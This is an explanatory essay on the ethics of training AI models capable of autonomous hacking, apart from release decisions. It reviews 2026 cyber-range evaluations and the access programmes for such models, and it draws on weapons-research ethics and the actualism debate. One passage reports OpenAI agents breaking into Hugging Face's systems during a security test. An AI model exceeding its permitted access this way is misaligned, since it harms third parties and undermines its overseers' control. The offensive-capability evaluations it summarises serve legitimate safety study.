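# The ethics of training AI models that can hack on their own, apart from the decision to release them

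## What the question is, and what these models can do

Autonomous offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find flaws in software and use them to break into computer systems over many steps, without a person directing each one. Models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, showed this capability in tests during 2026. Public argument about these models has mostly concerned the access decision, the choice of who may use the finished model: nobody, the developer's staff, vetted outsiders or the public. The training decision comes earlier, when a developer starts or continues a training run that it intends or expects to produce the capability. The ethical question is whether the training decision needs a moral justification of its own, whatever the developer later decides about access.

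### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. It can be as simple as a missing check on who is requesting a file. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack, and writing one is often harder than finding the flaw. Many flaws are useless on their own because other protections still keep attackers from anything valuable, so attackers combine several into an exploit chain.

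When a program's maintainers learn of a vulnerability, they write a patch to fix it, which some users install within hours and others never install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Attackers value zero-days because they work even against an organisation that installs every patch immediately.

Finding a flaw to fix it takes mostly the same skill as finding one to attack. An engineer examining a web browser for either purpose reads the code, looks for a place where the programmer's assumptions could fail, and builds an input that tests her guess. If she works for the defence, she will often write a working exploit too, since a demonstration is the quickest way to convince a busy maintainer that the flaw is serious. She can then report the flaw, or keep it and use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test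 of how well the company's model GPT-6 Astra wrote exploits. During the test, the model found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers so that they could be fixed.

This property is usually called dual use. Anthropic used it to explain how its model Claude Mythos Preview got its security skills. It said a model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find and fix its vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't mention attacking software, but the same reasoning applies to that.

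Some hacking skills, such as hiding from a victim's monitoring, have little to do with repair, although companies hire testers to rehearse this one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the score for hiding barely changed from OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol (51% to 52%), while the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but it suggests that hacking skills need not all improve together.

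### Where a developer could stop

A model passes through five stages before outsiders can use it, and a developer can stop at each.

| Stage | What happens | How the developer could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The developer fits a very large network to text and computer code by having it predict what comes next | Not start the run, or end it early |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program; a grader marks the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely | Leave out security tasks, or pause or end the run |
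| Testing | Staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do and how it behaves | Retrain the model, lock it away or delete it |
| Internal use | Staff run the model for their own work, which can include building its successor | Forbid such use, or allow it only after set tests |
| Access decision | The developer chooses who else may use the model | Keep it in-house, or admit only vetted users |

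The table simplifies what happens in practice. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test them along the way. The difference between two checkpoints can be large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, received an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and then a newer one. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI reported that the newer one was clearly better at simulated attacks. A developer who considers safety only when a new product is ready would miss such a change.

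Models also run programs and use tools during training and testing, so they can do damage before anyone has decided who may use them. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents (models that work through long tasks unaided) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI's conduct that summer shows that developers do have points at which they can stop. In August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI also describes an evaluation after training that tests whether the model behaves as intended and can block its internal use.

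These stops were all about how to train the model safely. OpenAI resumed the large run once new security requirements were in place, and its account of the pause gives no sign that it considered leaving the capability out. A developer can take every precaution in the table without asking whether it should train a model to have this capability.

### What the models can do

AISI has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small target and find a hidden piece of text. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

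Such an exercise covers one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a mock network for practising attacks) modelled on a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model begins with access to the network and gets no help. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

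A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts may still be reliable enough for an attacker, who can try again. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for The Last Ones than for a real target such as a bank, because the range had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. Against an alert security team, one failed attempt might well make the next less likely to succeed. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside.

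That result was soon out of date. In the May tests, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also estimates how quickly the length of task that models can handle is growing. It measures length by the time a human expert needs, using experts' estimates where it has no timings, and then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend. The figures are less reliable for the newest models because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and these models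 solve nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how far their ability extends. AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which lowers the scores.

OpenAI measures its models against capability thresholds, levels of ability at which its own policy demands extra safeguards. On 1 September 2026 it declared that Astra had met the one it calls Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A model qualifies if it satisfies either of two conditions:

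- It can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems in the real world, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed vulnerabilities, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then used Astra to attack a browser and an operating system whose makers had hardened them with extra layers of protection, and it turned previously unknown flaws in both into working exploit chains.

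Irregular, the outside evaluator, was more reserved. It judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two teams tested different things. Still, the company itself judges whether a model has crossed its threshold, so the "Critical" rating deserves a little less confidence than the test results behind it.

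The newest evidence, dated 1 December 2026, comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a much harder range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has strong security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through it for models to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range.

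The costs are perhaps more informative than the success rates. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. At those prices, almost anyone who had the model without its safeguards could afford a run.

AISI switched the safeguards off for the test, and there are other substantial caveats. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The range ran automatic protection software but had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows defence for technical reasons. The lack of defenders matters most. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now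 probably need people actively defending the target, because simpler settings have become too easy for the models, and that such tests cost far more to build. The results may also understate what the models can do, since AISI did not measure what a skilled person could achieve with a model's help and expects that bigger budgets would improve the results.

On the same day, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the state of security that the NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive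 Capabilities* quotes him as writing that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also expected open-weight models as capable as Astra, which anyone with the hardware could run and alter, to appear during 2027.

Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less novel. The NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC found these used known weaknesses and gave attackers no power that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. There is now good experimental support for the claim that certain models can break into a fairly well protected network unaided, but whether they can do so against an alert defender remains open.

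### How access became the centre of the debate

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The company feared that attackers would exploit a broad release, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). It published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

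Instead of releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to the model. They could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in widely used free software before others had a comparable model. Anthropic added $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security. The company reported that Mythos Preview had by then found thousands of zero-days.

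The arrangement prompted questions about access. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, observed that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the project necessary and estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. Even the sceptics focused on access. According to Epoch AI, they argued that Anthropic must have exaggerated the danger, because GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and its launch led to no catastrophe.

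Later decisions followed the same pattern. OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but limit its advanced security functions to a small group of testers at first, and then to defenders in a programme named Daybreak Blue. In October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) page announced three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. By the end of the year, companies had fairly developed practices for deciding who could use such a model.

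Platformer's column *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, came closer than most to addressing whether such models should be trained at all. It called Glasswing's premise, that the only way to protect people from dangerous models is to build them first, deeply uncomfortable. It also pointed out that the model's existence had made Anthropic a more tempting target for thieves, a risk that remains even if only approved users can use the model. Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior American officials before launching Glasswing, though it had already trained the model by then.

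The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, maintains that the abilities of today's models follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. If that is right, developers could see the hacking ability coming, and they chose to continue training with some idea of the result. That choice can be examined separately even if the ability came from general progress in programming, as Anthropic says, and no developer specifically chose to create it.

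Suppose Anthropic's access decision in April was faultless, so that every organisation it admitted was trustworthy and every flaw they found went to someone who could fix it. The company would still have made a model that could break into other people's systems, and it would have done so without first asking any of them. Did the decision to train the model need its own justification, or is a good decision about access enough to justify it?

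## Whether training can be judged apart from release

Philosophers could answer that question in two broad ways. On the derivative view, training matters morally only because it makes later uses and harms more or less likely. On the independent view, training has moral weight of its own, which a good decision about access does not remove. Someone who holds the derivative view can still object strongly to a training run that may make a great deal of harm more likely. The two sides disagree about whether any objection remains after counting those effects.

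Existing writing on the ethics of hacking tools is of limited help because most of it is about release. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) review how security professionals have handled dual use, including debates over how to disclose flaws, how to release attack tools and whether to teach attack techniques. They advise withholding a tool from the public if it helps attackers much more than defenders. They also suggest that review boards, like those that oversee dangerous biology, could assess new security models before publication. Both proposals apply only after the tool has been built.

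### Three claims about training

"Training is an ethical issue in itself" can mean at least three things, which differ a lot in strength:

- Training needs its own justification. The developer must have good enough reasons when it starts the run, and can't leave it to the access decision to supply them.
- Some reasons against training remain even if the developer never releases the model.
- Training is wrong whatever the benefits.

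Someone who holds the derivative view can still accept that training needs its own justification. Training happens well before anyone decides who may use the model, and if it raises the chance of serious harm, the developer needs a reason at that time for taking the risk. On the derivative view, training needs no justification if it makes no difference to anyone's prospects.

It is also compatible with the claim that some reasons against training would remain even if the model were never released. A thief could copy the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could do damage during a test. OpenAI accepts at least the last of these risks. It warned that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without any malicious user, during internal development as well as in deployment. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)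 described work on stronger safeguards across every stage of training. A later section covers the harm that outsiders suffered in 2026. The independent view holds that there is a further reason against training, which would remain even if all these risks were zero, or which concerns something other than their size.

The claim that training is wrong whatever the benefits conflicts with the derivative view, on which large enough benefits could outweigh any harm. Someone who holds the derivative view could still predict that the benefits will never be large enough in practice, but evidence could overturn that prediction. The independent view doesn't require an absolute ban either. Most people think breaking a promise is wrong in itself, but would still break one to save a life.

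### A sealed model, a stolen model and a lucky one

Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into well-protected networks, tests it on machines with no outside connection, is alarmed by the results and deletes every copy before anyone uses it. In the end, the project cost only some electricity and salaries. But the developer didn't know at the start that it would end without harm. While the model existed, someone could have stolen it, or management could have changed its mind and released it. Starting the training run may therefore have been wrong on derivative grounds, meaning because of what it could have led to.

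To see what the independent view adds, we can assume that none of those risks exist: no one can steal the model, it cannot escape, and the staff are certain to delete it. The only objection left on the derivative view is the waste, while on the independent view there should be another, though it is hard to say what. Similarly, if a chemist worked out the recipe for a new poison alone in a locked room and then burned her notes, we might want to know why she did it, but it would be difficult to name anyone she wronged. This counts against any version of the independent view on which the mere existence of a dangerous model is a wrong.

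In practice, deleting a model does not undo all the effects of training it. The staff still know how they trained it and, perhaps more importantly, that the method works. Both pieces of knowledge make the next such model cheaper to build, even if the developer always planned to examine the first one and then delete it.

A developer might train a model for defenders, vet each of them carefully, and still lose the model to thieves who use it for attacks. Only better security or a decision not to train would have protected the victims, so a good access decision isn't enough to justify training. This conclusion is consistent with the derivative view, because the chance of theft was an effect of training from the beginning. The measures that OpenAI announced for Astra in August included better protection and encryption for its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Unlike someone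 who steals a rifle, a model thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft and can't recover what was taken.

How harshly we should judge this developer depends on how likely theft looked beforehand. If it had protected the weights thoroughly and the remaining chance of theft was tiny, training may have been the right decision despite the bad result. The victims might still complain that the company put their systems at risk without asking them. That complaint makes sense only on the independent view, since it would hold even if the risk had been low.

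In the last case, a developer trains the model recklessly, skipping safety tests, barely protecting the weights and giving no thought to who will use it. By luck, nothing goes wrong. Only hospital security teams ever use the model, and they repair thousands of flaws with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) distinguishes objective obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, including those the agent doesn't know, from subjective obligations, which depend on what the agent believes or has evidence for. If only actual results matter, the reckless developer did what it objectively ought to have done. But it acted badly given its evidence, and we'd rely on that judgment in deciding whether to let it train another model. A developer can't know the actual results when it has to decide, so the derivative view can guide it only if the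 view judges training by the evidence available at the time. The discussion below uses that version of the view.

On that form of the derivative view, the reckless developer made a bad decision. On the independent view, we can add that it wronged the people it endangered, even though none of them were harmed. Most of us think something similar about a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Of these cases, this one best supports the independent view, but it supports a claim about exposing other people to a risk of harm. That claim doesn't depend on it being bad to make a model with these skills.

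### Forge's case against weapons research

John Forge, an Australian philosopher of science, does defend a premise of that sort, for weapons. Forge, in *Designed to Kill* (2012), argues that taking part in weapons research is wrong because its primary purpose is to produce the means to harm others, and that the attempts to justify it fail. His interest in the subject began with the atomic bomb. Put together from several of his writings, the argument runs as follows:

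1. It is wrong to harm people without justification, and the only justification is that the harm prevents at least as much harm as it causes.
2. The same goes for knowingly providing other people with the means to harm. Forge calls this the means principle.
3. Weapons research produces designs, which people can use again at times and places that the designer can't foresee.
4. The designer therefore can't have good reason to believe that her work meets the standard in step 1, so the work is unjustified.

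The means principle is meant to address a researcher's protest that she only does calculations in a laboratory and has never hurt anyone. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), Forge grants that she harms nobody directly, but she still knows what a weapons laboratory is for.

The argument depends mostly on the point about designs. A rifle rusts, but its design can last indefinitely unless someone loses or destroys it. Galliott and Forge discuss this in an exchange of letters, *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Forge thinks that the Soviet factories that built T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion were fully justified. But the design outlived the invasion, and the Soviet Union used other tanks of the same type to crush the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution of 1956.

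His other main example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that the Nazis would build one first. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme. Szilard and other scientists proposed demonstrating the weapon on an uninhabited island, but the people who had made it had no control over how others used it. The authorities ignored the proposal, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japanese cities.

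Forge argues that a defensive purpose doesn't justify weapons research, because no weapon is inherently defensive. A missile shield that can protect a country from attack can also protect an aggressor from retaliation. A precise bomb can hit a bridge and spare the hospital beside it, but someone could also aim it at the hospital.

Forge has varied in how strict a rule he draws from this. The abstract of *The Morality of weapons research* describes his account as not absolutist. In 2007 he was willing to allow research under an immediate threat of aggression, provided that the researchers kept the rights to their work, licensed it to the state until the threat had passed, and had the remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted that this might be utopian. By 2021 he had concluded that a moral person doesn't do weapons research at all.

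The argument has a weak point between steps 3 and 4. Step 1 requires the harm prevented to at least match the harm caused. When Forge (2021) applies this standard, he says that the designer can't have good reason to believe that her weapon will have *only* justified uses. That is a much harder test, which almost nothing would pass. A design could have some terrible uses and still prevent more harm than it caused. Forge (2014) answers that the harms extend into the future in unknowable ways, so the designer can't calculate the net harm either.

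But if the future is that hard to predict, she can't know what harms her work would prevent either, and ignorance alone gives her no more reason to abstain than to go ahead. Forge's reason for abstaining is that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, whereas providing the means to harm is. Jai Galliott, his opponent in the exchange, rejects this. He thinks that people with more power and resources have a greater obligation to act when a problem arises, and that withdrawing from the work doesn't discharge it. Anyone who agrees with Galliott on this will find Forge's ban far too strong, even for rifles.

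Forge's position also has elements of both the derivative and independent views. He says that one could call weapons research wrong because it risks harm, which is a derivative reason, though he doesn't normally put it that way. He also says that once an autonomous weapon is operational, someone has already done wrong, even before any army deploys it, because a new way of harming now exists. That is an independent reason, and the case of the sealed model challenges it.

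### Whether a general-purpose model counts as a weapon

AI developers could reply that their models aren't weapons. People use them to write programs, summarise documents and answer questions, and Happe and colleagues note that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for cybersecurity.

Galliott similarly objects that cars kill people, yet we regulate cars and drivers rather than forbid anyone to design a new car. Forge answers by distinguishing three kinds of purpose. The primary purpose of an artefact is what its designer designs it to do. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when a rifle deters an attacker because it could kill him. A secondary purpose is a use that the design happens to allow, such as holding a flower in the rifle's barrel. Designers always bear responsibility for the primary purpose. Killing is not the primary purpose of a truck, so its designer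 is not to blame when a terrorist drives one into a crowd.

A general-purpose model isn't a weapon by this test, so Forge's argument doesn't apply to it. But the test fits these models badly. Holding a flower is an accidental use of a rifle, whereas hacking depends directly on a model's understanding of software, which makes it look more like a derivative purpose. Developers also measure hacking ability in model after model and publish the scores, while truck makers don't test how effectively their trucks could be used to run people over.

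The means principle gives a different result because it depends on what the maker knows. A developer that goes ahead with a training run it expects to produce hacking ability is knowingly providing the means to harm, whatever else the model is for. (The next section discusses how much it matters whether the developer intended the ability or merely foresaw it.) Taken strictly, however, the principle also applies to truck makers, who know that a few of their customers will use their trucks to do serious harm.

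We could separate the two by asking how much the new artefact adds to what a malicious person could already do. Another truck design adds almost nothing, while an AI model that can take over a company's network unaided adds a good deal when few people have the skill to do it. This seems the sensible place to draw the line, but it is a matter of degree and depends on consequences. In this form, Forge's argument does extend to general-purpose models, but it then rests on a reason that someone with the derivative view would have accepted anyway.

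His point about designs applies better to AI models than his point about purposes does. A stolen rifle design is useless without a factory, but a trained model is both the design and the product, so anyone with a copy and the hardware can run it as often as they can afford to.

Two differences favour the developers. Software makers repair flaws, so a given model may become less dangerous as its targets improve, whereas people remain vulnerable to bullets. And a developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off any user at any time. Forge thought revocable licences might be utopian for weapons, but they are normal business practice for AI companies. Unless someone steals or publishes the weights, the developer keeps a kind of control that Kalashnikov and Szilard never had. Whether that control helps to justify training depends on how the developer will use it later, under pressure.

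### Professor Procrastinate

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) gives a version of a standard philosophical example for choices of this kind. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He has the time and is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, though nothing would prevent him from doing so. That is the worst outcome, and the result of declining is somewhere in between. The question is whether he should accept.

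According to possibilism, a person ought to do something if it is part of the best series of acts she can perform over her life. Procrastinate can accept and write, so he ought to accept. According to actualism, a person ought to do something if what would actually happen afterwards is better than what would happen after any alternative. Procrastinate wouldn't write, so he ought to decline. The two views agree about what he is able to do, but disagree about whether his own predictable failure should count when he decides.

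Each answer has an awkward consequence. Following possibilism can lead to disaster. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, a student will kill herself if the professor accepts and then lets her down, yet on possibilism he still ought to accept. Actualism seems to excuse people from their duties because of their bad character. It can also imply that someone ought to do something dreadful. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but on actualism he ought to kill the one.

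Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, accept both that Procrastinate ought to decline, if the options are accepting and declining, and that he ought to accept and write, if the options are whole courses of action. He can't do both, but they argue that he can still avoid doing anything wrong. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write, so the reason for declining would no longer hold.

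Possibilists can say something similar with conditional obligations. Procrastinate ought to accept the invitation and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline. Both camps can also agree that a friend who knows him well should tell him to decline, though possibilists can still insist that he has a duty to accept and write.

According to a third position, securitism, what an agent ought to do depends on what he can secure by what he intends now. If a firm decision today would lead Procrastinate to write the review, he ought to accept and write it. If no decision today would have that effect, he should treat his later laziness as a fixed fact when he decides today, much as he would treat another person's laziness.

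### A developer that expects to give way

Training a model and restricting it to vetted defenders corresponds to accepting the review and writing it. Training it and then loosening the restrictions until attackers can use it corresponds to accepting and not writing, and not training it corresponds to declining. A developer that defends a training run by describing how carefully it *could* restrict access is reasoning as a possibilist, whereas an actualist would ask what the developer will actually do.

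The record so far is mixed. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026, it said it would eventually release the model (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). It made wider access to the model's advanced security functions depend on its own confidence in the model's calibration (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that its limits would keep some agencies and businesses from legitimate defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). So part of the pressure to widen access comes from people with a legitimate need for it, who are harder to refuse than people whose only claim is that they will pay.

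Companies also revise their promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The commitment was about training, not access, so it is only indirect evidence about how long an access restriction would last. However, OpenAI delayed Astra's release by some weeks, and wider access need not be reckless if it comes with adequate safeguards. This evidence suggests a real chance that a developer will loosen its access restrictions, but nothing near the certainty in Procrastinate's case.

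A company also has less claim to the possibilist's optimism than a professor does. Possibilism concerns what the agent herself can do. If a government compels the developer to hand over the model, the later choice is no longer the developer's. A new board or owner creates much the same problem, because the executives who promise restraint at the start of a training run may have left by the time it matters. Szilard's sincere good intentions made no difference to the people who made the later decisions.

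Securitism seems the most useful of the three positions because it lets a developer count its good conduct after training in its favour only as far as it can secure that conduct now, for instance by giving an outside body a veto over wider access before training begins. By this standard, sincere plans count for little if later management could drop them.

Actualism is dangerous here because, as the murderer example shows, it can let agents use their own predicted misconduct to justify what they do now. Suppose a developer argues that it had better train the model today because, if it holds back, it will panic next year, rush to catch up and drop its safeguards. If the prediction is true, actualism supports the argument. The natural response is that the developer could hold back now and also not panic next year. Expecting to behave badly later is a reasonable ground for caution, but it's a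 suspicious ground for taking a risk, especially one the developer already wants to take.

If a developer expects to widen access until the model does more harm than good, the dispute between actualists and possibilists hardly affects the decision. Actualists say the developer ought not to train the model. Possibilists say it ought to train the model and keep the restrictions but, given that it won't keep them, it ought not to train. On either view, a director or regulator who is asked for advice should recommend against training.

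### Putting numbers on the decision

A real developer is uncertain about what it will do, so it has to deal in probabilities. On the derivative view, with the developer's own likely conduct included, the value of training is:

**Value of training = sum over access outcomes of (probability × value) − harm during development**

Not training has a value of zero. The numbers below are invented and only show how the formula works.

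| Access outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer seals the model | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only defenders use it | 0.7 | +10 | +7 |
| Broad misuse | 0.2 | −30 | −6 |

The products add up to +1. Subtracting a development harm of 2 leaves −1, so on these numbers the developer shouldn't train. The best course, in which only defenders ever use the model, is worth 10 − 2 = +8. A possibilist who is sure that the developer can keep to that course will judge training by the +8, while an actualist will judge it by the −1, so they can disagree about whether to train even if they agree on every figure in the table.

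A small change in the estimated chance of misuse can reverse the answer. If the chance of sealing stays at 0.1 and *q* is the probability of broad misuse, then defenders-only use has probability 0.9 − *q*. The total is 10(0.9 − *q*) − 30*q* − 2, or 7 − 40*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is 0.175. Lowering the estimate of misuse from 20% to 17% would therefore make training look worthwhile, and nobody can estimate the chance of misuse that precisely. For a real model, the formula is mostly useful for finding which estimates the decision depends on.

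A developer that trains a model and then seals it still ends up at −2, because the harm from developing it has already happened. Being able to lock the model away later is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

On the same numbers, a developer could reason sensibly at each stage and still carry out a project it should never have started. After training, no decision can recover the 2. Sealing the model is now worth 0. If the developer doesn't seal it, the probabilities of the other outcomes become 0.7/0.9 and 0.2/0.9, which gives an expected value of (7 − 6)/0.9, or about +1.1. So the developer will prefer to open up access, and on these figures it will be right, even though the project as a whole was a mistake. Training therefore needs its own assessment even on the derivative view, because some of the losses have dropped out of the calculation by the time of the access decision.

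The formula fixes the value of not training at zero, which is an important simplification. If a rival would have built a similar model anyway, that value is different. A later section discusses this argument.

### What the formula leaves out

On the independent view, the formula can be accurate in every term and still miss something.

This calculation adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. The +10 may go to large companies that the developer has chosen to admit, while the −30 falls on a small clinic that never heard of the project. The calculation also treats the developer's own misconduct as just another risk. If half of the 0.2 probability comes from theft and half from the developer breaking its word, the two count equally, although the developer answers for them in very different ways.

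One could try to repair this by subtracting another term, *w*, for the wrong done to the people put at risk. On the derivative view, *w* is zero. On a moderate independent view, it is positive but finite. A *w* of 3 would reduce the best course from +8 to +5, and training would still be justified if the developer could be trusted to stay on that course. A *w* of 9 would rule out training even if the developer were certain to stay on it. If training is wrong whatever the benefits, *w* is infinite. Such an absolute ban looks hard to defend, because a large enough benefit to other people ought to count for something.

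Some objections, though, aren't about harms that can be weighed against benefits. A surgeon who operates on a patient without her consent may cure her, and may have had every reason to expect that he would. She can still object that the decision was hers to make, and he doesn't answer that objection by showing that the expected benefits were greater than the risks. Likewise, if people whose systems a model could break into are entitled to some say before a company builds it, the company owes them that say even if it is certain of the +8.

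## Capability that was intended, foreseen or avoidable

AI developers often say they never set out to make a model that could break into computers, and that the ability came with improved programming skill. Three developers could end up with equally dangerous models after making different decisions. One trains its model to hack, another trains its model to program and expects hacking ability to follow, and a third trains its model to program without foreseeing the hacking ability. Judged only by results, the three training runs are equally good or bad, but most people would blame the developers differently.

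### Training for it, expecting it and being surprised

Some developers do train models specifically for security. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) took two freely available Qwen models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and collected a small set of expert-checked documents, including vulnerability records, catalogues of attack methods and rules for detecting intrusions. Another AI model rewrote these as textbook chapters, questions and conversations, and the researchers trained the Qwen models on the results, using a single machine with eight graphics processors. Average accuracy on security benchmarks rose by 13.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. The benchmarks covered exam knowledge, threat analysis and spotting flaws in code. The training was for security expertise, which is only part of what a hacker needs, and none of the benchmarks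 required a model to carry out an attack.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber is a clearer case. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities" and meant for vetted defenders. The model refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary version, and it can analyse compiled software (programs in the form that computers run) without the source code. Lowering refusals only lets people use an ability the model already has. OpenAI describes the skill with compiled software as new, so that is the ability it set out to create.

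By April 2026, OpenAI expected hacking ability to come from other work. In the same announcement, it wrote that steady progress in agentic coding, meaning programming over many steps without help, had direct implications for cybersecurity. It also expected its next models to soon overtake even the best purpose-built security models of the day, including one it had just trained.

Anthropic is the best example of a developer that may have been surprised by its model's hacking abilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, and that they emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The jump was large. Anthropic tested its models on a set of flaws, since patched, in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus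 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Mythos Preview's general ability was also higher than expected from earlier progress. A comment under the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's figures, which put the model about 5.8 points above the trend line on an index that had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. That is roughly five months of extra progress. The index doesn't measure hacking specifically, so this is only indirect evidence that the model's hacking ability was a surprise.

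But Anthropic's statement is about what it trained the model to do, and a company could truthfully say the same even if it had predicted to the month when the model would be able to hack. In March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The word "currently" suggests that somebody there expected the gap to close. Anthropic may therefore have expected its models to get better at exploiting vulnerabilities, but been surprised by how quickly that happened with Mythos Preview.

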